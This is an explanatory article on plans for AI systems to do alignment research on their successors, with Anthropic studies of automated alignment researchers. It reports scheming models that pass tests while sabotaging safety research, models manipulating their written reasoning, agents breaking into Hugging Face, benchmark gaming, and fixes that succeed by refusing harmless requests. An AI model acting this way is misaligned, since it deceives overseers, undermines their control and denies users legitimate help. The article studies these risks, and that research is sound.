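# When a technology can finance or build its own safeguards

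## What does it mean for a technology to finance or build its own safeguards?

Some plans for handling a dangerous technology rely on the technology itself to help invent the safeguards or to earn the money for them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has such a plan for artificial intelligence. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that the company's most urgent aim is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target date for the automated researcher. By its own measurements, the company already has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

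This plan is circular. Pachocki writes that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how AI systems apply what they learned in training to new situations, and that one is unlikely to come soon without the help of more powerful AI. But people would want such a theory before building more powerful AI, because it would help them predict whether the new system will behave well. OpenAI would therefore have to build and use the stronger system to learn how to make such systems safe. Pachocki acknowledges the difficulty. In the same essay, he judges that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he asks for slowdowns alongside the automated research.

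A self-built safeguard is a protection that the dangerous technology itself helps to invent, produce or operate. An AI system provides one when it devises a safer training method for its successor, or when it reads other systems' work and flags what looks wrong. A self-funded safeguard is paid for with revenue or wealth that the dangerous technology creates, as when a mining company sets aside part of its income to clean up the mine.

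Financing safeguards and building them fail in different ways. A company that has grown rich on a product may be willing to spend billions on making it safe and find that nobody knows how, or that the work takes ten years when the danger is two years off. When the technology builds a safeguard itself, there may be no obligation to use it. If a laboratory's AI works out a safer way to train the next model, but it is slower and more expensive, a laboratory racing a rival may not adopt it. Self-built safeguards can also inherit the faults of whatever made them. A safety method from an untrustworthy system may itself be untrustworthy, whereas a dollar buys the same amount of safety research whoever earned it.

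### Training, agents and alignment

A modern AI system, or model, is a very large set of numbers that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Engineers set these numbers by training the model rather than writing it line by line. A computer measures how far the output falls short of what the trainers wanted, changes the numbers slightly to improve it, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict vast quantities of existing text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a numerical reward for good results. Pachocki says people grow a model more than they design it. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, as neuroscientists can in a brain, but they cannot fully describe what the whole model does.

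An AI agent is a model that uses tools to work towards a goal. Agents can browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) on monitoring. They may work for hours between human instructions.

Alignment means making such a system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Developers mostly use two methods. The first is to reward the model during reinforcement learning for behaviour that fits a written specification. An AI usually does the scoring, so this safeguard is already partly self-built. Pachocki writes that this method works well on average but depends on which situations the training covered. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, they respected a boundary against manipulating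 people but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The second method is to choose or write training texts that teach the model good conduct. However, enough further training on very hard objectives can teach a model to distort its good-sounding reasoning until it permits whatever achieves the goal.

A model can be misaligned without being deceitful, for example if it extends a rule badly to a case its trainers never thought of. A more serious possibility is scheming, in which an AI system strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming system would behave well whenever it expected a test, so people would learn little from its good test results. If it were assigned safety research, it could also do that research badly on purpose.

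### How much AI research AI already does

The AI industry increasingly uses its own products to make the next ones. AISI's November 2026 *Technical primer* describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. AISI calls the growing delegation of research work "AI R&D automation", and the end point at which the process needs no human intervention "recursive self-improvement".

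Nobody has reached that end point, but companies are moving towards it quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

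Code is also only one part of research. In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader index, which found that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives more detail. To "lead" a task means to do most of it from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. The share Claude led was under 1% in February. By August it did at least a collaborator's share in more than 90% of the work, but it ran none of the measured work entirely on its own.

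METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other laboratories' models.

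For now, people make the decisions. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but OpenAI reports that staff still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Anthropic likewise finds Claude weakest at choosing goals, though the gap may be narrowing. Its researchers took 129 moments at which a colleague had gone down an unhelpful path and asked various models for the next step. Claude, acting as judge, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On a separate set of moments where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time.

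### Three plans for AI

The most direct plan gives alignment research to AI systems, with each generation helping to align the next. OpenAI adopted this plan in 2023, when it set out to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, arguing that people will not be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Pachocki repeated the idea in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), writing that researchers will need AI systems that test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives with them. Piper, a critic, writes in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that staff would read the results of experiments that AIs ran, review reports that AIs wrote, and try to check that the AIs were still on task.

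Another plan, which researchers call scalable oversight, keeps people as the judges and gives them methods, often AI-assisted, for judging work they could not judge unaided. AI companies already use simple versions. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they are merged. The company calculated in retrospect that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Automated monitors also watch AI agents as they work. 凤凰网 reports that one monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. Another reviews finished work and flags some 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reader.

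The remaining plan is to use wealth from advanced AI to pay for safety research, defences and repairing harm. The technology would make the companies that sell it much richer, and perhaps whole economies too. Altman and Pachocki list faster economic growth with widely shared gains as one of three main goals for OpenAI, and AI companies have made pledges about their future wealth. Altman and Pachocki also compare AI to the car, which they say became broadly beneficial only because societies built seatbelts, traffic laws, crash testing and roads around it.

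### Four tests for a circular plan

Circularity alone is not a reason to reject these plans. Toolmakers use a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe, and programmers use the old version of a compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, to produce the new version. Both practices are sound because a check outside the circle catches errors. Toolmakers measure the parts with a gauge, and programmers test whether the compiled programs give the right answers.

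AI research has virtuous circles like this. With each new model, Anthropic repeats a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic cautions that the result does not carry over directly to training large models, but people can verify the speed-up without relying on Claude's own account, by timing the code and running the fixed checks.

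Alignment has no such clock, and an error that slips past the checks becomes an input to the next round. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment of today's models compounds as they build their successors, growing more frequent and less understood until people lose control. It also describes one in which the models turn out to be aligned well enough, and to have good enough research judgement, to find solutions that people have not reached. The circle is the same in both futures, so it cannot be what decides between them. Four questions get closer to what does:

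- Does the safeguard arrive before the harm? A café that means to buy a fire extinguisher out of its first year's profits has none if the kitchen catches fire in March. OpenAI concedes that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace with capabilities, and AISI warns that faster AI research could outrun people's ability to measure what new systems can do and to test protections against them.

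- Can anyone tell whether it works? A householder can press the button on a smoke alarm and listen. For AI systems, AISI speaks of monitorability, the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it functions as intended. OpenAI has relied chiefly on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out on the way to an answer. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less dependable, partly because newer models do more without writing their reasoning down and partly because they are getting better at manipulating what they write.

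- Is the check independent of the thing checked? If you set one clock by another, comparing the two will not tell you the right time. Anthropic's 26% figure has this problem, because Claude studied how the company carried out each kind of task and a separate Claude model then graded how much of it Claude did. Two models from one family may well share a blind spot. METR came from outside, but it had only limited access, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

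- Is someone bound to deliver it? A landlord who holds a deposit can mend the broken window whether or not the tenant keeps a promise to pay. After the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it undertakes to slow down or stop again if it finds a risk unacceptable. The company would make that finding itself. Pachocki wants to turn such commitments into mandatory safety bars, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

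## How is AI supposed to align the AI that comes after it?

In 2022 Jan Leike, then a researcher on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed that people stop trying to solve the whole alignment problem themselves, because a complete solution might be beyond them. They might still be able to build one AI system that is aligned well enough, and good enough at research, to speed up the work of aligning its more capable successors. Leike borrowed the name for this system from software start-ups, which call the simplest version of a product worth using a "minimum viable product".

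Such a system would not have to be cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It would not need the open internet either. People would only have to recognise good ideas among its suggestions, which Leike finds a lot easier than having them. One drawback he saw is that much day-to-day alignment research looks like any other AI research, so a system that could do it could probably make AI more capable too.

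### From Superalignment to the present plans

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) turned the proposal into a programme with a four-year deadline and a pledge of computing power. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist. To train a model on tasks too hard for people to judge, the team planned to have AI systems help evaluate other AI systems, and to study how models carry over what they learn on supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. It would then use automated searches to check the trained model for bad behaviour and suspicious internal mechanisms. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether the checks caught them.

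In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Daniel Filan that summer, Leike said he expected to automate the work one type of task at a time, rather than one employee at a time. He wanted to reach 99% or 99.9% of tasks, because the tasks people still do by hand limit how much research gets done. If all tasks take people equal time and automated tasks take none, automating 90% lets the same staff finish ten times as much research, and automating 99% lets them finish a hundred times as much. Anthropic has already run into this limit in its engineering, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code.

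*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (July 2025) described Superalignment as abandoned. The team no longer exists, but the idea of using AI to align its successors persists at OpenAI, where Pachocki now wants the increasingly automated research process to build up safety cases, step by step, for more capable systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

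Leike has moved to Anthropic, and his goal has hardly changed. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he writes that people have to build a model that does alignment research as well as they do and that they trust more than themselves to do it. He does not think they have to directly align a superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human. He reports that Claude already does most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what other models did, and has passed the interview in which Anthropic's alignment team asks job candidates to brainstorm research ideas.

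Google DeepMind has committed itself less to using AI to align later AI. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that AI may have to take on more of the safety work if research accelerates, but that building an AI safety researcher is not the main aim of their approach. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still call that paper the best statement of their team's vision. The team has nevertheless moved people onto aligning current Gemini models, partly in case near-future versions drive AI research.

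### One turn of the loop

The most exact description of the plan comes from critics of it at AISI. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, treat AI development as a numbered series of agents, each more capable than the one before. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on ways to align Agent N+1, the next in the series.
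2. Together they draw all their evidence into an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence). The vertical bar means "given".
3. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1. It joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2.
4. The loop starts again, and people hand over a larger share of the work.

To be good enough, an assessment must show low risk and be calibrated. Assessors are calibrated if, for example, about 97 of every 100 agents they give a 97% chance of being safe are in fact safe. A developer who runs the loop honestly can therefore find that Agent N+1 is too risky to deploy, and then has to wait or try something else.

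The division of labour between people and agents changes a great deal from early turns to late ones. In an early turn, an agent might build test scenarios, run them on the new model and flag suspicious answers. People would choose what to test, decide how far the results apply to real use and write the assessment. In a late turn, the agents would invent new lines of research and new measures of success, and would also write the assessment. Bowkis and colleagues compare the people at that stage to a funding body that reviews the results of its grants.

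### Why this is an argument by induction

Mathematicians use induction to prove that something holds for every number in an endless series. They show that it holds for the first number and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The alignment plan has the same form. If Agent 0 is safe, and a safe agent working with people can establish that its successor is safe, then people can reach an AI of any power through a chain of safe agents.

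Agent 0 has to be capable enough to help and still be safe to use, which may not be easy. Filan suggested to Leike that an AI that can come up with original ideas, plan, and understand misalignment well might already be dangerous. Leike replied that nobody knows in which order AI systems will acquire their skills. Developers could measure how well a model lies, or copies itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how much it helps. They could also give it small, well-defined tasks that don't require long-term goals. The order has not been encouraging so far. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. But high-level planning is still a minimal share of the research work that OpenAI's staff delegate to them, according to Fortune (2026).

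The gap between one agent and the next also has to be small enough for Agent N's research to cover it. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not produce large, sudden jumps in general ability. This assumption, which they call approximate continuity, lets them test their methods as they go. The size of each step depends on how often a developer hands over to a new agent. In March 2024 Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. If a developer had handed over once a year, the length of these tasks would have grown more than twentyfold at the first step and eightfold at the second. Shah and colleagues also point out that continuity does not limit the speed of progress in calendar time.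 If twenty small steps happened in a month, people would have a day and a half to check each one.

Bowkis and colleagues put a less obvious requirement in a footnote. Each assessment must show that the next agent is safe, and also that people will be able to judge that agent's research well enough to assess the agent after it. Suppose everyone correctly concludes that Agent 5 is not scheming, and Agent 5 then honestly produces a long argument that Agent 6 is safe, using concepts no human has met before. Agent 5 could still be mistaken, and people cannot tell whether its argument is right, so the chain should stop there.

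A mathematical induction is certain for any number of steps, but an assessment gives only a probability that a handover will succeed. The chance that every handover succeeds therefore falls as more are added. If each succeeds with probability 0.97, independently of the others, the probability that all succeed is 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74, for ten handovers and just under a half for 23. To be 95% sure of ten successes, a developer would need each handover to succeed with probability 0.995.

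Nobody has measured the true figures, and there is no good reason to expect handovers to be equally risky or independent of each other. The table shows how much these two assumptions matter. In every row, the first handover has a 3% chance of going wrong.

| How the chance of failure behaves | Chance that all ten handovers succeed |
|---|---|
| It stays at 3%, independently each time | 0.74 |
| It halves with each handover | 0.94 |
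| It rises by one percentage point with each handover | 0.46 |
| It stays at 3%, but people catch and repair half the failures before deployment | 0.86 |
| All ten handovers stand or fall together on one assumption | 0.97 |

The risk could shrink if each agent is a better safety researcher than the last and leaves better tools behind. It could grow if the agents' work gets harder to check faster than checking methods improve, or if deadlines tighten. A team can repair a fault only if somebody notices it. It can stop if it knows it hasn't found a way to align Agent N+1, but it will carry on if it is convinced by a mistaken assessment. If the agent it then deploys is scheming, that agent can sabotage the research on all its successors.

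As the bottom row shows, a fault common to all ten handovers makes an unbroken run of successes more likely, just as ten people are more likely to all arrive safely in one car than in ten. Shared faults do harm when they occur within a single assessment. If a dozen studies of Agent N+1 all rest on the same mistaken idea, their agreement is weak evidence, and the chance of failure was above 3% all along.

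Halving the size of each step doubles the number of handovers, so it helps only if it cuts the risk of each handover by more than half. Twenty handovers with a 1.5% risk each are about as likely to all succeed as ten with a 3% risk each.

### Which research to hand over first

Whether the risk grows or shrinks depends a good deal on the kind of research the agents do. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people judge its quality. Sometimes they only need to check whether a number goes up, such as the speed of a program. In ordinary science they ask whether an experiment fits the hypothesis, what new predictions follow and whether the mathematics is correct. In fields such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, they have little to rely on except their own reflection. Carlsmith considers humanity's record of reaching agreement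 in those fields much weaker.

Alignment research includes both empirical and conceptual work, the two kinds that are harder to evaluate. Training a model to hide a goal and then testing whether a detector finds it is empirical work, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating that. Deciding whether success on this test is evidence about a far more capable model is closer to conceptual work, because no experiment can settle the question before that model is built.

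He proposes using the first kind of research to make the second safe to automate. Automated empirical researchers would run a very large number of experiments on evaluation methods. Some help a person judge a piece of research, for example by having another AI point out its flaws. Others involve examining the AI that produced it. Researchers could give a model problems whose answers they know, work out when it reasons well and when it goes wrong, and learn to predict how it will behave on problems they cannot check. Better methods of both sorts would give people some grounds for relying on an AI's conceptual work.

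That helps, but someone still has to judge whether good behaviour on checkable problems will carry over to uncheckable ones, and that judgement is itself conceptual. Carlsmith also doubts that assistance can close every gap. He finds it hard to imagine average online gig workers evaluating new research in string theory, however much AI help they had. Leike's team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on methods for supervising difficult fuzzy tasks, those on which experts may disagree about what counts as success. He writes that the team made little progress and does not really know why. He thinks automation can go a long way without solving this, since judging which research is worth doing takes up only a very small part of his colleagues' time. However, those judgements can still determine how valuable the rest of their work is.

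In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides the work slightly differently. He counts designing tests and measures as conceptual work, although empirical researchers usually do it. Once the measure is chosen, an agent needs much the same skills to improve a model's alignment score as to improve its coding score. Companies are already building those skills, so he sees no need to speed up their development. He would rather have people work on better measures, so that automated experimenters have worthwhile targets when they become available in large numbers.

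He also adds direct alignment work, a category that Carlsmith's division leaves out. This is the engineering work of making a particular AI system more aligned, whereas the other two categories are scientific research into how such systems work. An AI might search training data for examples that teach bad habits, monitor a model during training, or score its answers against a written specification, which AI systems already do. Anthropic has also begun automating the later, alignment-focused stage of training, and in August 2026 it described its first results as early positive signals.

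In the most extreme form of direct work, an AI that already cared about being aligned, and was honest with itself, would help decide how training should change it. If it started out aligned enough, each change would tend to correct its remaining faults, and the risk would fall from one step to the next, as in the second row of the table. But if it started out with certain slight faults, it might preserve them or make them worse. Cotton-Barratt says it is hard to be confident which of these cases a system is in.

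### When people can step back

None of this settles when people should stop checking. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives an early answer for when a developer asks AI advisers whether another system is safe. The advisers must be at least as competent and well informed as the people who would otherwise decide, and they must reliably give their best judgement. In 2025, Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, extended this into two conditions for handing responsibility to AI altogether.

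Under Clymer's capability condition, the agents must outperform the people they replace at everything relevant to the task. To test this, a developer could work with the agents for several months, try hard to trip them up, and give them problems with known answers. For instance, it might remove all the safety research of 2024 from an agent's training data and ask the agent to rediscover the results. Under the trust condition, the agents must be about as safe as they look, and must stay at least as trustworthy as the people they replace until the task is done. Clymer expects this condition to be harder to verify, since a scheming agent would also get through the months of testing.

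Both conditions compare AI with people. Meeting them would show that handing the research over to AI is safer than keeping human researchers in charge, but both options could still be very dangerous.

A company can also hand responsibility to its AI without deciding to. Clymer imagines agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, as much as 5,000 people do in an eight-hour day. A human researcher still has to press "approve" before anything is deployed, but would not know if the agents were faking their safety results. In Clymer's view, the company has then already handed over responsibility, regardless of its formal procedures.

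Carlsmith points out that automated alignment research does not have to go that far. Agents could work without waiting for permission while people read the results as they came in and stepped in when something looked wrong. This keeps a human check on the agents for longer, though it slows the work somewhat. But the people at the start of the chain will not stay in control of the agents at the end, which will be able to do things that nobody at the start could prevent. People will be relying on each agent's trustworthiness to carry over to the next.

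### The case for trying

The argument for the plan begins with the fact that few people work on alignment, training more takes years, and they think at human speed. If AI systems greatly accelerate capabilities research while safety research still depends on those few people, Carlsmith expects disaster unless the remaining problem turns out to be small or companies show great restraint. Leike put the point more optimistically to Filan, saying that a laboratory can add more AI systems to do research just by buying more chips.

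Carlsmith also argues that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best humans should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build the aligned superintelligence on their own, they could also build the AI researcher first and have its help with the rest. If they couldn't, the AI researcher may be their only way to get there. He grants that people might fail with or without its help, but automated research could still be useful in that case by producing evidence of the danger strong enough to persuade companies and governments to stop.

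Humans can also understand the goal, at least at first. Leike argues that alignment researchers will be able to read and follow what a human-level automated researcher does, because it will be working in their own field. Companies that hope to sell AI for science or engineering also need to know whether its results are right. Carlsmith expects them to put a lot of effort into finding out, though perhaps too late to help with alignment.

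Leike also argues that automation should favour safety because the field is so small. This holds only for some ways of dividing automated research between safety and other AI work. If 100 people work on safety and 2,000 on making AI more capable, giving each group 10,000 automated researchers would raise the safety group from a twentieth of the other group's size to more than four-fifths. But making everyone in both groups ten times as productive would leave the ratio at a twentieth.

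## What has AI-run alignment research achieved so far?

Anthropic has published two studies in which Claude agents did alignment research for days at a time with very little human help. In both, people chose the problem and built an automatic score, and the agents looked for ways to raise it. The agents made fast progress and outscored human researchers, though the comparison with humans was uneven in both studies.

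### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked on weak-to-strong supervision. Leike and others at OpenAI introduced this problem in 2023 to imitate the position people would be in if they had to train an AI smarter than themselves. A small model stands in for the human and labels training examples, making many mistakes, and a more capable model learns from the labels. If the capable model copies the labels faithfully, it ends up no better than the small one, but it may already know enough to learn the intended task without learning the errors.

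The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the same student gets after training on correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that scores 60% has a PGR of 0, one that scores 70% has 0.5, and one that scores 80% has 1.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion. Both are tiny by current standards, so each training run took less than two hours. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Wen and colleagues held back two other tasks, checking whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct and doing the same for computer code, to test whether the agents' methods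 would carry over. For each task, some test questions resembled the training data and others came from different or harder collections.

Each agent worked in its own isolated workspace but shared findings on a forum and exchanged code with the others. Agents could send predictions to a separate server, which held the correct answers and returned a PGR. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. Without these different starting points, the agents soon converged on a few ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Prescribing a fixed sequence of steps also hurt performance, because agents free to choose their own steps ran small tests of an idea before committing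 to a full training run.

After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached at most 0.23. In the example above, raising the PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 would raise the student's share of right answers from just under 65% to just over 79%.

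The agents had some advantages. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they put in a combined 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and the researchers were tuning known methods rather than searching for new ones. Still, the agents' methods were real ideas that people could follow. One method, which had a PGR of 0.75, checked the teacher's labels against the student's internal representations of the examples. If the student represented two examples as similar but the teacher had labelled them differently, at least one label was suspect. The method trained only on the half of the data that fitted best. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time understanding and verifying such solutions than they would have spent inventing them.

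A bigger problem with the 0.97 is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked. This let them choose methods partly by their scores on the test questions, so some of the 0.97 will be luck or a close fit to those particular questions. The two tasks that the researchers had held back give a fairer picture. On those tasks, the agents could adjust a method's settings but not the method itself. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human result. Another leading method scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's own first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

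Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training systems. The method had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the test score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied it badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the model's own opinion of each example. They may be right, and this was a single test of one method, but nobody has yet shown that the agents' discoveries help a model anyone would deploy.

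### Training away ten kinds of bad behaviour

Weak-to-strong supervision is a stand-in for a future problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied faults that models have today. They first released the work in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and limited the claim to failures that researchers already know how to measure. They also revised the abstract to claim that the methods "largely" preserve the model's other abilities, rather than preserve them without qualification.

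The team picked ten failures and, for each, a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and explained it in a short paper that the agent could not change once results came in. A separate Claude monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the method passed, the agent had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate program then scored the result and posted it for all five agents to see.

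Three to five benchmarks, or standard tests, measured each failure. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the distance from the untrained model's result to a perfect result that the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

This has the same form as PGR, but its ceiling is a perfect score. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), so an agent could not do well by mastering one test and ignoring the others. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets zero overall.

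The table gives the best result for each failure. Chen and colleagues then tried the chosen method on a larger model, and the last column shows that model's size relative to the original.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 2× |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when someone presses it | 82% | 4.5× |
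| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading | 79% | 2× |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% | 1.8× |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 2× |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% | 3.7× |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% | 4.7× |
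| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 2.7× |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 2× |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 2× |

Each failure also had a hidden test for the same fault in a different setting. The agents never learned which benchmark it was, and the operating system blocked them from reading its data. On all ten failures, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvement also held on the larger models, though the largest had only 14 billion parameters.

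Chen and colleagues used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a separate check on the ones they chose. They used Petri, an automated audit in which one AI invents situations that might lead the model to misbehave and another grades its worst behavior from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every failure and conversation length, but the improvement was sometimes much smaller than on the benchmarks. In three-turn conversations, the best prompt-injection method lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to the safest score. The best deception method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks, but it lowered the audit score only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did just as well in the audit, so the agents' later work on deception may have mostly improved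 the model's scores on those benchmarks.

Claude also filled nearly every role in this process. It devised the methods, approved the code, ran the audits and graded them. The hidden benchmarks provide some outside check because other researchers wrote them.

### What the fixes cost

It's easy to make a model safer by making it less useful, so Chen and colleagues tested each trained model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following precise instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model did clearly worse than the untrained model on any of these tests, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for its result lay entirely below the untrained model's.

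With only 200 to 300 questions per test, these intervals were wide, and the check could detect only drops larger than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Knowledge scores held steady or rose for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores for seven. Instruction-following fell for all ten, and for five of them, including the deception and jailbreak methods, it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance. But if the training had no effect and each result was equally likely to go up or down, all ten would drop only about once in a thousand times. The ten results are not fully independent, since some share the same original model, but the decline in instruction-following looks real. Chen and colleagues write that the check rules out a collapse in the model's abilities but does not certify that they are unchanged.

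They also ran the agents for a week on two much larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and asked the agents to reduce ten kinds of harm at once. They added a check that rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that passed every check scored about 22 on the combined safety measure. The highest-scoring method reached 48, but partly by refusing requests it should have helped with. Of the 73 methods that the checks rejected, 69 had increased refusals of harmless requests. Without a refusal check set in advance, the winning method would have been one that made the model safer largely by making it less willing to help.

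The choice of benchmarks matters as much as these side checks. Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others that measure the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap in one case and widened it by 12% in the other.

### What the contest with researchers shows

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to describe a training method. The team then built each method as described and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

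The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. On jailbreaks, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea that passed the ability checks closed 10%. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while the average human idea closed 20%. The best human proposal did far better than that average, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%.

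But the researchers wrote down a method and submitted it without being able to test or fix it, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and saw a score after each. The agents should therefore win even if the researchers have better ideas. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the winning score somewhat. Chen and colleagues accordingly do not treat this as a direct comparison. They think agents can find promising methods on a scale that people can't match, and that people can then refine them. The difference in cost supports this view, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

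A fairer contest would let the researchers see scores and revise their methods over several days, or would judge the agents only on their first attempt. Chen and colleagues did neither, but they did compare 30 new agent runs that started from the human ideas with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so current agents may not need a researcher to point them in a direction on problems like these. Human ideas still mattered, because the agents began every run by reading research that people had already published and relied on it heavily. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used variations of one published technique, in which the model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers.

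Chen and colleagues also ran a small version of the plan in which one AI aligns the next. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

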